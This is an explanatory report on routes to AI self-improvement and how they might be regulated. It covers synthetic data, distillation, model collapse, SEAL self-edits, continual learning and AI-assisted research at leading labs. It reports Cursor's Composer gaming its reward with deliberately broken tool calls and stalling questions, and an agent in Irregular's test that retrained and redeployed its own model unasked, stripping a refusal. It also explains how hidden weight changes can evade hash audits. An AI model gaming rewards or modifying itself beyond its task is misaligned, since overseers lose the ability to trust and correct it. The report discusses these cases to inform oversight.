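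This training raised the average score of a 30-billion-weight model on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, while the best fixed set of environments raised it to 53.0. Most of the improvement came in logic and algorithm puzzles, and scores in competition mathematics rose by only about one point. The variety of the environments depended on human writing. The system showed the designer passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents, and without them diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that every environment is different.

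Companies use similar methods on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an agent that built 1,827 training environments. For a later model, DeepSeek kept its usual training methods and put its effort into data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training, the stage after initial training on bulk text. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and correct.

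Several agents cooperate to make each coding task. One picks a starting point in a real software project and decides what a solution must achieve. Another builds the environment and removes anything that would give the solution away. Several more attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. People still supply the raw material, which includes public code and the work sessions of employees and partner companies. DeepSeek says the model's ability to construct tasks "remains far from perfect".

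*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler way to get checkable tasks, which is to insert bugs into working code and have a model find and fix them.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, one model improves another. A stronger "teacher" answers many prompts, and training adjusts a "student" to reproduce the answers. Unlike a model that learns from its own successes, the student can pick up solutions it would never have found. In a newer form, the student writes the answer and the teacher guides it token by token. Nvidia used this form to combine the skills of more than ten specialised teachers in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

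Nvidia also used Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to write training data, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases. In a trial on a smaller Nvidia model, adding legal data raised the average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. Models wrote part of that data, and the rest was extracted from official sources.

Distillation can replace web text entirely. *It's All Training* (2026) used a leading model's output to train two smaller models, one to write questions and the other to write reasoned answers. The two models produced almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some other documents. A model with 600 million weights trained only on those tokens. After far less training than a Qwen model of similar size, it scored 0.7 points lower on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice tests. It did worse on questions that need broad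 knowledge of the web.

Smaller companies can in effect multiply their computing power severalfold by distilling larger models, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The article cites Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies did this illicitly. But a company with the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Distillation mainly helps other companies catch up, while the leaders depend more on verifiers and specialised teachers of their own.

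### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on generated data is that it makes models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Models first lose rare material and later converge on a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

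Models trained on other models' output lose information mainly by chance. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences misses it 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that learns only from that sample can't recover the fact, and neither can its successors. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

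The same thing happens to a normal distribution (a bell curve) if you draw 60 samples from it, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with each new curve. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, which is slightly closer to them than the true mean is. Each round therefore keeps, on average, only 59/60 of the variance. After 40 rounds, an average of (59/60)⁴⁰, or about 51%, is left.

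A standard correction, dividing by 59 instead of 60, keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. The average stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances.

They also tested a small language model, fine-tuning each version on text generated by the previous one. When they used none of the original data, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Performance declined only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

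*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, from the same year, gave an early form of the standard reply, which is to add generated data to human data instead of replacing it. If six of the 60 samples in every round of the bell-curve example come from the original distribution, the expected variance levels off at about 92% of its starting value. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model is and on how the amount of training data changes.

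A second reply is that developers filter generated text before training on it, whereas Shumailov and colleagues studied its "indiscriminate" use. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data did much better than unverified data and sometimes better than the full human-written set. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, for a simple statistical model, whether filtering improves the next round depends on how much data the model generates, how strict the verifier is and whether the verifier is biased.

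Filtering generated data is not enough to prevent model collapse if the reference data covers only part of the field. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that check generated data against their own small, unrepresentative collections, and so filter out the variety that would have prevented collapse. Even a perfect check for correctness doesn't preserve variety, because a thousand near-copies of one correct solution would all pass. DeepSeek accordingly treats low-value model output as hidden duplication and removes it from its bulk training text.

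Model collapse is a real danger for careless developers, but it is no reason to expect the leading companies' loop to stop, because they can keep their human data and have strong reasons to filter model-made data.

### Where no verifier exists

A more serious limit is the lack of good data in fields where answers are hard to check. Transformer describes the dispute over this limit. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI to automate its own research first, because code is easy to check and the experts are close at hand. He expects it then to discover ways of learning from far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

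Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that AI research itself depends on skills for which little data exists, such as managing a huge computing cluster or judging which experiments are worth running. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI developers, reports that a shortage of human expertise already limits production. His environments for teaching models to resist hidden malicious instructions need specialists in such attacks, who are scarce.

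Recent results give each side some support. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches leading models on standard agent benchmarks but still trails much larger models on tests that require expert scientific knowledge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), however, extended the loop to tasks without a checkable answer. A third model, the judge, scores the solver's responses and trains alongside it. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the researchers gave it pairs in which one response should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

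J-Zero beat earlier methods by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without checkable answers and kept improving for ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. But the main experiments used models with only 4 and 8 billion weights, and the judge began as a ready-made scoring model. A better-looking answer to an open question may also be wrong in ways that no judge inside the loop detects.

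Both sides expect the loop to need new discoveries, and they disagree mostly about whether AI would make them in months or in years. Legislators would have time to act if the discoveries took several years, but they can hardly count on that delay when companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

### Generated data as a legal trigger

Generated data has some appeal as a legal trigger because models demonstrably improve by training on it, and at least some of it exists before the model that learns from it. The obvious measure is the share of synthetic tokens in the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) shows that a willing developer can report this share. It lists its datasets with their token counts, and two categories of synthetic web text make up 30% of the first training phase.

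An outsider would need the company's records to check a figure for the synthetic share of its training data. Even the company may not know the true share, because web pages already contain a lot of unlabelled AI text. A law would also have to decide whether machine translations, cleaned-up court documents and model-written summaries of human articles count as synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* groups filtered and synthetic web text together, at 49% of the tokens in its first phase, so readers can't work out the synthetic share from that figure.

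A developer could also get below a threshold for the share of model-made training data by adding ordinary web text. Worse, the share does not measure how much the data improves the model. Post-training can produce large gains with few tokens compared with the trillions used in bulk training.

A rule triggered by any use of synthetic data would be too broad, because it would cover nearly every current model. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that reports on five leading model families all describe synthetic data as central to training for agents. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model meant to run on users' own devices, also reports using it.

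A high threshold for the share of synthetic training data would pick out the wrong models. The smallest model in *It's All Training* has 56 million weights and was trained entirely on synthetic text. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and by that measure the model took about 1/600,000 as much compute to train as the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

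The computing power used to generate data is a better measure of effort. Transformer cites guesses that it makes up around 20% of AI companies' computing power, and in small projects it can rival the amount used for training. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports using about 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to generate 1,000 practice conversations, as much as the reinforcement learning of its small model took. Lawmakers who base rules on training compute therefore have to decide whether to count data generation.

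A company's use of chips and electricity leaves traces outside the company, but those traces do not show what the chips were doing. A model that writes training examples performs the same kind of computation as one that answers customers, so a regulator would need usage logs to tell them apart. A company could also buy finished data or distil another firm's model, in which case most of the computing would be attributed to someone else.

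Requiring developers to keep provenance records, which document where training data came from, would be more useful than using those records to trigger regulation. For each generated dataset, a regulator could ask which model wrote it, what human material it started from, which verifier checked it and how often that verifier errs. The record could also list how many examples were generated and accepted, and which models later trained on them. Developers who run large pipelines already need much of this information. DeepSeek, for instance, re-audits its tasks whenever a new training run uses them. But *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* notes that the developers of leading models neither release their synthetic datasets nor describe in detail how they made them.

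This duty, like a duty to log self-edited code, would suit large developers that a law already covers. Inspectors could test a record by having independent experts or a second verifier check a random sample of the accepted examples.

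## Models that update their own weights: the SEAL experiment

When a model writes training data, the developer's pipeline still determines how training uses it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that gives the model more control over that step. SEAL shows a language model a new document or puzzle and has it write instructions for its own retraining, which the training code then carries out. Of all the published experiments, this comes closest to a model that changes itself, but it rewrites no code. VentureBeat nonetheless quoted an enthusiast who described SEAL as "an AI that can rewrite its own code to get smarter".

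### How training changes a weight

Each step of training applies one rule to every weight it adjusts:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts w × x. For x = 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18 and the prediction to 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05. The calculation uses only the example, the right answer and the current weights.

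Adjusting billions of weights for every new document takes a lot of computation, so SEAL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's large grids of weights, the updated model uses W + c × B × A, where B and A are thin grids and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,000 × 4,000, it holds 16 million weights, while B (4,000 × 32) and A (32 × 4,000) together hold 256,000, or 1.6% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly.

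### The two loops

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of facts that follow from the passage. The training code fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and this list. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. In the loop's basic form, a self-edit receives a reward of 1 if the updated copy does better than the model did before, and 0 otherwise. The training code then fine-tunes the model on the self-edits that received a reward, so that it writes more like them. More elaborate reinforcement learning methods proved unstable.

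For the experiment with passages, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. In each round, they tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, using three separate training runs per self-edit because results vary by chance. They then kept the best self-edit for each passage. Each round required 750 small updates, which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Checking one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than checking a mathematics answer against a key. They ran two rounds, after which further rounds added little.

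### Facts and puzzles

The test used 974 questions about 200 passages that had not been used in training. The table shows how many the model answered correctly after updating on one passage at a time.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
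| The passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the bare passage barely raised the score. Restating the passage added 6.2 points, and learning how to restate it added another 7.3. The small model scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, but each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points, so the result is best treated as a tie. The small model needed only two rounds of practice to match GPT-4.1.

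The second experiment used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Here the self-edit consists of training settings. The model turns on or off four ways of generating extra examples from the given ones, chooses which tokens count towards the error, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A Llama model with 1 billion weights trained on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of those 40 attempts, 29 led to a correct solution (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop and none when the model saw the examples but did not train on them.

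A single configuration designed by people scored 100%. That score somewhat overstates the designers' skill, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings. For the same reason, SEAL's 72.5% is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary ARC puzzles. The experiment does show that a very small model can learn to configure its own training much better than it does at first.

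### What the model leaves to the training code

SEAL's model has no more information about its weights than any other model has, and it writes self-edits from the passage or puzzle alone. It cannot predict which weights a self-edit will change or what else will change as a result. It learns by trial and error which kinds of text tend to be followed by better scores.

People also supply the test questions and reference answers for each passage, and without them there is no reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they did not test this.

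In the original SEAL experiment, people wrote the instruction that told the model what sort of text to produce, such as "produce a list of implications". In a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write this instruction and choose the main training settings. When the model had a record of earlier instructions and their scores, it peaked at 45.1% of questions correct, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction. Without the record, it did about as well as the weaker of two human-written instructions. In both versions, its proposals soon became nearly identical. The rule that turns text into new weights stayed fixed throughout. Cheong and colleagues write that any improvement comes "not from inventing new learning algorithms" but from finding better data and settings.

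Better models may narrow these gaps. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's creators, told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits, though the team had not tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new fields.

### Forgetting

When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to the same model, its performance on questions about earlier passages declined steadily but didn't collapse. The method included nothing to prevent this decline. A model's knowledge is all stored in the same weights, and each gradient step is calculated to reduce the error only on the current text, so it can overwrite what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main obstacle to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release.

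*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, which SEAL uses for its updates, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several model families and sizes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which the model acts as its own teacher. The method scored 48.8 on a programming benchmark, compared with 42.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, and averaged slightly higher on unrelated tasks (42.4 against 41.4).

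Rehearsal, which mixes a sample of old material into each new lesson, also reduces forgetting. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models several bodies of facts in sequence. After five later updates, one model retained 19% of what it had first learned. With rehearsal, it retained 85%. In a longer cycle with rehearsal, however, a larger model kept its old knowledge but became worse at learning, and its score on new tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over six tasks.

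### Learning after release

When a model seems to learn about a user, its weights usually do not change. Instead, the scaffold saves notes in a file and puts the relevant ones into the model's input next time. This memory can improve with experience. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes MemRL, which raises or lowers each note's usefulness score according to how well the task went, so that it selects better notes later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also studies agents that learn from feedback with frozen weights. Deleting the memory file restores the earlier behaviour, whereas a change to shared weights affects every user of the model.

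*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt rewriting with weight updates on streams of changing tasks and found that neither was always better. Methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning on the weights handled changed facts best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

At least one widely used product, the coding tool Cursor, already updates a model's weights based on how customers use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on customers' reactions. Software collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts the reactions into rewards. The company then computes new weights, tests them for regressions and releases them if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours.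 In a trial with users, edits by the updated model stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

The company, not Composer, designs the reward and decides what to release, so this is a very fast version of ordinary product development. Even so, Composer learned to exploit gaps in the training setup that its developers had not foreseen. Because the pipeline threw out examples with broken tool calls, Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed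 that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Giving each customer a self-updating model would be harder. Pari told VentureBeat that changing weights while a model is in use "will also require new systems infrastructure", because providers now serve many people from identical copies of a model.

The case closest to the popular picture came from a laboratory test in September 2026. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one downloadable model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. When researchers asked the agent to fix wrong answers in the application, it traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. This also replaced the model that would power the agent in future. The researchers had not told it to train anything, but they had given it the weights, training tools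 and the means to deploy the result. Agents often failed to complete all the steps, and they were less likely to propose retraining when there was an easy fix in the application's code. The agent was repairing software and had no stated aim of improving itself, so a rule that applied only to systems with such an aim would not have covered it.

### Small updates with large effects

Suppose a model can work out the right repair for 60% of programming tasks, but always ends its commands with the wrong bracket, so its scaffold rejects them all. An hour of fine-tuning on one chip could correct the bracket and raise its score from 0% to 60%. A second developer might spend 1,000 chip-hours training a model on a subject it already knows well and raise its score by half a percentage point. The first update would use a thousandth of the computing power and raise the score 120 times as much.

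Counting changed weights is no better. The units in a layer of a network can be put in any order, as long as their connections move with them. Shuffling them changes nearly every number stored for that layer but leaves the model's answers the same, apart from tiny rounding differences.

In real updates, too, neither the size of the change nor the fall in training error reliably shows how much a model's abilities will change. All the updates in SEAL's puzzle experiment used add-ons of equal size, yet success ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the examples and settings. Liu, Lu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries, one at a time. Scores rose by 10.7 points on libraries it barely knew and by 2.7 on the one it knew best, although training error fell normally in both cases. When they later stored updated models in a compressed format, an update that changed 1.2% of the stored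 values reduced general ability as much as one that changed 34.6%.

The effect of further training also depends on which version of the model it starts from. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a model on its own programming solutions, and its performance rose and then collapsed. After twenty more steps, the best saved version solved 81% of problems on the first attempt, while the collapsed version solved none.

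### Hashes and the five-hour release

A weight change does better on observation than on the other three tests for a legal trigger, because it can leave an exact record. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one weight among billions gives a completely different string, and the string reveals nothing about the weights. A developer could therefore file the hash of each version with a regulator and keep the model secret. Training logs would also record the data, the settings and which person or system started the run.

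The hash has to cover everything the model computes with. A LoRA add-on can sit in a separate file, so the main file keeps its old hash. Liu, Lu and colleagues demonstrate a subtler case. Compressed models round each weight to one of 16 levels. If 0.10 is a level and everything from 0.05 to 0.15 rounds to it, a running model can use 0.13 while the published file still shows 0.10. They stored between 83% and 99% of a set of new facts in these differences. Rounding the weights again reproduced the published file exactly, so an inspector who hashed only that file would see no change. They aimed to make updates easy to audit and undo, and they do not claim that tests of the old model apply to the new one. For a model that runs on a company's servers, somebody must also confirm that the filed hash matches the weights in use.

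A trigger limited to models that update their own weights would have the same loophole as one for self-edited code. As Zweiger and colleagues point out, one model could write the self-edits and another could receive them. A trigger for any weight change would close the loophole, but it would catch every firm that fine-tunes a model to answer customer emails, and a single round of SEAL would set it off 750 times. It could also push developers towards memory files, which would help inspectors because they can read those files.

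Still, frequent updates create a problem that legislators need to address. A rule that requires a single round of testing before release works only if people keep using the model that was tested. A developer that released an update every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year, too many for outsiders to evaluate each one thoroughly. If a law used training compute to decide whether a modified model counts as new, most of these versions would not count.

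Comparing each version only with the previous one is not enough either. Twenty updates that each lower a score by half a point, too little to notice in most tests, add up to a drop of ten points. In one sequence of six updates by Liu, Lu and colleagues, the score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by a total of 13.7 points, while scores on three other tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7. Developers would need to compare every version with the last fully evaluated one, and repeat the full evaluation when the difference passes a set limit or after a fixed period. They would also need to keep the evaluated version so that they could return to it.

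The quick checks in between must look for other changes in behavior, such as lost refusals, as well as lost quality. In Irregular's experiments, retraining by an agent removed a refusal that the model had learned. The model would still have passed a test of coding skill, and the change reached every service that relied on it.

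## AI that does AI research inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

People designed the pipelines that retrain SEAL and Cursor's Composer, but the leading AI companies now give much of this kind of design work to AI. Automated AI research worries regulators more than the other routes to self-improvement because it can speed up all of them. An AI that does research can write scaffolds, build training data and look for better ways to adjust weights.

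*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two opposing views of the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers think it leads towards full automation, perhaps with a rapid rise in ability and less human control. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. Choosing between these views requires knowing which steps of the research AI has taken over, and whether the remaining steps limit the overall pace.

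### One improvement on its way through a laboratory

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it trained on the hardest documents last. Before the company uses this idea to train its next model, somebody has to write the code, try it on small models, analyse the results and decide whether to adopt it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public account of how much of this work AI does.

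People still set most of the direction. Claude can work out how to reach a given goal, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. To track that judgement, the company picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

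At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Claude can help a researcher who has gone wrong, but nobody knows at the time whether that has happened. A laboratory that always followed the model would often replace a good step with a worse one.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

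The laboratory then tests the idea about document order by training small models several times with the old order and several times with the new one, because random variation between runs can hide a small gain. Agents can start such jobs and repair them when they fail. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

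In one safety project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, handling everything from hypothesis to analysis. If, for example, the weak model scores 60 alone and the strong model scores 80 after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 using only the weak model's supervision recovers half of the gap. In the actual experiment, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production.

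People have good reason to keep control of the decision to adopt an idea, because a document order that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a mistake can waste weeks of work on an expensive cluster. AI can watch the final training run for faults, but the run still takes as long as the chips need. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself" because staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

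### AlphaEvolve and the agents that followed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early case with measured savings. A person gives it a program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps promising versions as starting points for more changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches in a similar way but edits its own scaffold instead of other programs.

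Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up one important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. That piece must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini had helped to shorten its successor's training, but the developers called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle of this feedback took months.

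Newer models do far better on small tasks of this type. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52-times figure does not apply to real training, because the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that a company's engineers have tuned for years leaves much less room.

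With AlphaEvolve, a person still chose the program and the test. Google DeepMind has since let agents choose some of the experiments. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on the company's podcast in November 2026 that agents control part of its computing budget and use it for experiments towards the next Gemini model. The company has not disclosed how much they control, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

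### What the companies say about their pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

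*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), however, reports that on 29 November Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing abilities. He was using the term in its broad sense, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it with both better models and faster releases, but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

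| Company and date | What AI does | Share of code written by AI | Reported effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Helps to debug the training and diagnose the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex | Not stated with this claim | Faster development, without a figure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Writes and reviews code, runs experiments towards a set goal | Over 80% of merged code | Work moves "much faster" |
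| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Automates some parts of research | Most production code | No significant overall acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Helps to design, train and debug successors | Not stated with this claim | Major factor in recent gains |

Both of Google's accounts could be true. Suppose AI makes researchers 30% more productive in a year when the next discoveries are 30% harder to find. Progress would continue at its old rate, but it would have slowed without AI. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without having accelerated progress. The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon, whose strong score Google had first attributed to other causes.

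Frequent releases are weak evidence of acceleration. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth, so they were partly variants of one advance. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google had earlier cited a quick series of smaller models as a sign of its lead in self-improvement. At that time, its best model ranked tenth on a widely used index, and its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late because internal candidates had not improved enough on the smaller models.

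In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development at the frontier. *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a second-hand Chinese account from 凤凰网, reports his claim, the broadest so far, that recursive self-improvement has begun to appear across the whole industry. He wrote that progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. The article also reports that critics suspect large laboratories want strict rules because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them.

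The companies have other reasons to overstate or understate how much their AI helps build better AI. A large contribution impresses investors, but it can also trigger expensive precautions under a company's own safety policy. The companies' statements may still be true, but a legislator should hesitate to treat either an alarming or a reassuring one as a measurement.

### From faster coding to faster research

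Figures on AI-written code, even accurate ones, are a poor measure of the speed of progress. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model four years closer, because nobody would have spent that time on them.

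Coding is also only part of a research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of which are spent on coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 4 days and the other work still takes 60, so the whole project takes 64 days and runs about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only about 1.7 times faster. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

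Faster coding can lengthen the other parts of a project. If code review takes 10 of the remaining 60 days, and the extra code doubles that to 20, the project takes 74 days and the speed-up falls to 1.35. At Anthropic, human code review has become a new bottleneck, and employees now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

AI can relieve some of these bottlenecks as well. If AI cuts coding from 40 days to 4, and review and analysis together from 20 days to 2, the project takes 46 days and runs 2.2 times as fast. Choosing what to do and waiting for experiments still take 40 days, which is most of the project.

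Anthropic anticipates the objection that choosing the right problem matters most. It replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. The company argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person can steer much more work, and progress will keep compounding.

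The first half of this argument is convincing, since a person with capable agents can test more ideas, but the second half needs more support. A tool might double the speed of research only once, and progress would then continue at the higher rate without accelerating further. For the speed to keep rising by itself, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

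### When progress would speed up by itself

Economists study this question with a simple feedback model of software efficiency, which rises when training needs less computing power to reach the same ability. As one measure of efficiency, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times, or about once every nine months.

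The model's central number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long.

| r | Research needed for the next doubling | Time for successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
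|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6 months |

Progress speeds up by itself only if r is greater than 1. With r = 2, the formula would fit an unlimited number of doublings into about 41 months, but something else, such as data or the remaining good ideas, would run short first. The calculation also assumes that AI needs no human help. While people still do necessary parts of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles the amount of research, so the loop is weaker than r indicates.

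Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version that allows for such gaps. They ask how much the rate of new discoveries changes when software efficiency rises by 1%. Part of the effect is direct, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The rest is indirect, because higher efficiency produces a more capable model, which does more research. The size of this indirect effect is the effect of efficiency on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research.

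For example, suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, which adds another 0.4%. The rate of discovery then rises by 0.7% in total, less than the 1% rise in efficiency, so efficiency grows more slowly in percentage terms. Acceleration sustains itself only when the total exceeds 1%. If AI does all the research and research input keeps pace with efficiency, this is the same condition as r > 1.

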